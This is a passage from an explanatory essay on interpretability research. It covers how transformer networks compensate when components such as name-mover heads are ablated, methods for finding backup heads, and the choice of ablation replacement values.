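*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding components like B. It starts with a set of components that the researcher already considers important. It then measures the effect of removing every other component, once with this set present and once with it absent, and ranks components by how much the effect grows. In the example, removing B lowers the logit by 0.1 when A is present and by 2.8 when A is absent, so B scores 2.7, while C scores zero. (The actual method measures changes in the probabilities of all tokens, not in one logit.) The paper also proves that no score based only on each component's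 behaviour in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

They tested the method on Wang and colleagues' name movers. In a slightly different set-up, removing the three heads lowered the difference between the right and wrong names from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examines only the intact model.

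Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers but held the eight backups at the outputs they would have had in the intact model, which is a nested counterfactual. The difference between the names fell by a further 0.57, so the backups account for some of the repair.

The method also worked outside GPT-2, but less well. In eight other models from six families, it identified heads that did more to complete the known mechanism than randomly chosen ones. In three of the eight, simply choosing the heads next in line for the same role worked at least as well. The method needs a good initial set of components, because it can only find backups for those that someone has already identified.

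Compensation causes related problems for faster methods that estimate the effects of many components from gradients, which measure the response to a tiny change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case inside a single attention head. A head's attention weights always add up to 1. If two tokens carry the same information, reducing the attention to one increases the attention to the other, and the output stays the same. The gradient is then close to zero, as if neither token mattered. The paper proposes a modified gradient that corrects for this.

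Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the indirect effect researchers usually measure for a component includes its interactions with other components. In the name-mover task, this hides some components and makes others look more important than they are. They found that changing the estimator and grouping components differently both fail to fix this in predictable ways.

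### What to put in place of a removed part

A network can't run with a component's output missing, so removing a component means replacing its output with something else. Wang and colleagues used the component's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who should receive the drink but preserves the grammar. They objected that zero, the simplest choice, is arbitrary because later components may rely on an earlier component's average output, and they found that using zero gave noisy results.

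Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, also prefer averages, or outputs from other prompts, because zeros can push a model far from its usual states. But Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that if only one prompt in a dataset reaches the greatest length, the average at the last position is just that prompt's own output. They propose instead using the constant that harms the model's performance least. The field hasn't settled on one method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros for its main experiments and repeats them with averages as a check.

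The choice of replacement also affects how much compensation a researcher sees. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens to which one head of Pythia-160M contributed most. When they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, the final rescaling amplified the remaining logits for 91 per cent of these tokens. The figure rose to 99 per cent when they used averages and 100 per cent when they used zeros. Replacing another head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head supported the token.

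Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They asked four models to judge statements true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one in the same words except for the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. For such a neuron, let m be the midpoint between its outputs on the two statements, and Δ its output on the other statement minus its output on the present one. Replacing its output with v then gives a dose of

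λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the output for the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron's output is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner (invented figures), so that m = 3 and Δ = −2. A researcher who replaces the output with 0 to delete the neuron's signal instead sends the opposite signal at three times its normal strength, a dose of −3. If the two outputs were 3.1 and 2.9, the dose would be −30. The same replacement can therefore be a far more extreme change for one pair of statements than for another.

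Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose and measured how much later neurons and similar small components contributed to the verdict. For 68 of the 81 they tested, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly with the dose. In 52 of these, it rose as the signal for the correct verdict weakened, which is the direction that would compensate for the loss. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two others fairly well.

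So compensation also occurs outside GPT-2 and Chinchilla, in four models from different developers (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters). However, the 52 are weak evidence of how common compensation is, because the researchers tested only components whose outputs favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The experiments also cover only one task, which has a one-word answer, and don't show how the largest commercial models behave.

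### Function or side effect?

The results could mean that networks learn during training to compensate for damage, or that the compensation is at least partly an artefact of putting a network into a state that no input could produce.

Rushing and Nanda started with the first view but moved towards the second when they discovered the effect of rescaling, which is a mathematical by-product. It is also hard to see how a network would benefit from coping with damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components, which would reward robustness even without dropout.

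Rescaling can't explain all of the compensation, though. When Gong and colleagues repeated their test with the scale held fixed, it separated the backups from other heads 98 per cent of the time, up from 94. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked. This is far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, perhaps because swapping a neuron's output for its output on a similar statement doesn't necessarily shrink the running sum.

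Compensation also depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups. If compensation were just a reaction to disturbance, removing them should have revealed the backups about as well as removing the name movers did.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a third account, in which later components already oppose a component's signal in the intact model. Removing that component ends the opposition, and nothing new switches on. This corresponds to erasure in the two equations above, and the straight lines are good evidence against a component that stays idle until the signal is gone.

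But a steady, proportional response can still have the function of compensating. The heater in Kennaway's simulation compensates, and it always follows the same rule. The straight lines show how the later components respond, but not why training produced that response.

Rushing and Nanda's own speculation, the "iterative inference" hypothesis, seems the most promising explanation. It holds that each layer refines the running sum, which serves as a draft of the answer. Several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. In more varied text, the backups sometimes copied names even when nothing had been removed.

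If this is right, the networks compensate because later heads do whatever earlier ones have left undone, and they don't need to be trained to handle damage. The hypothesis may not cover every kind of head. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that networks did not compensate for the loss of heads with some basic jobs, such as continuing a repeated sequence, though Gong and colleagues later found weak signs of compensation for those too.
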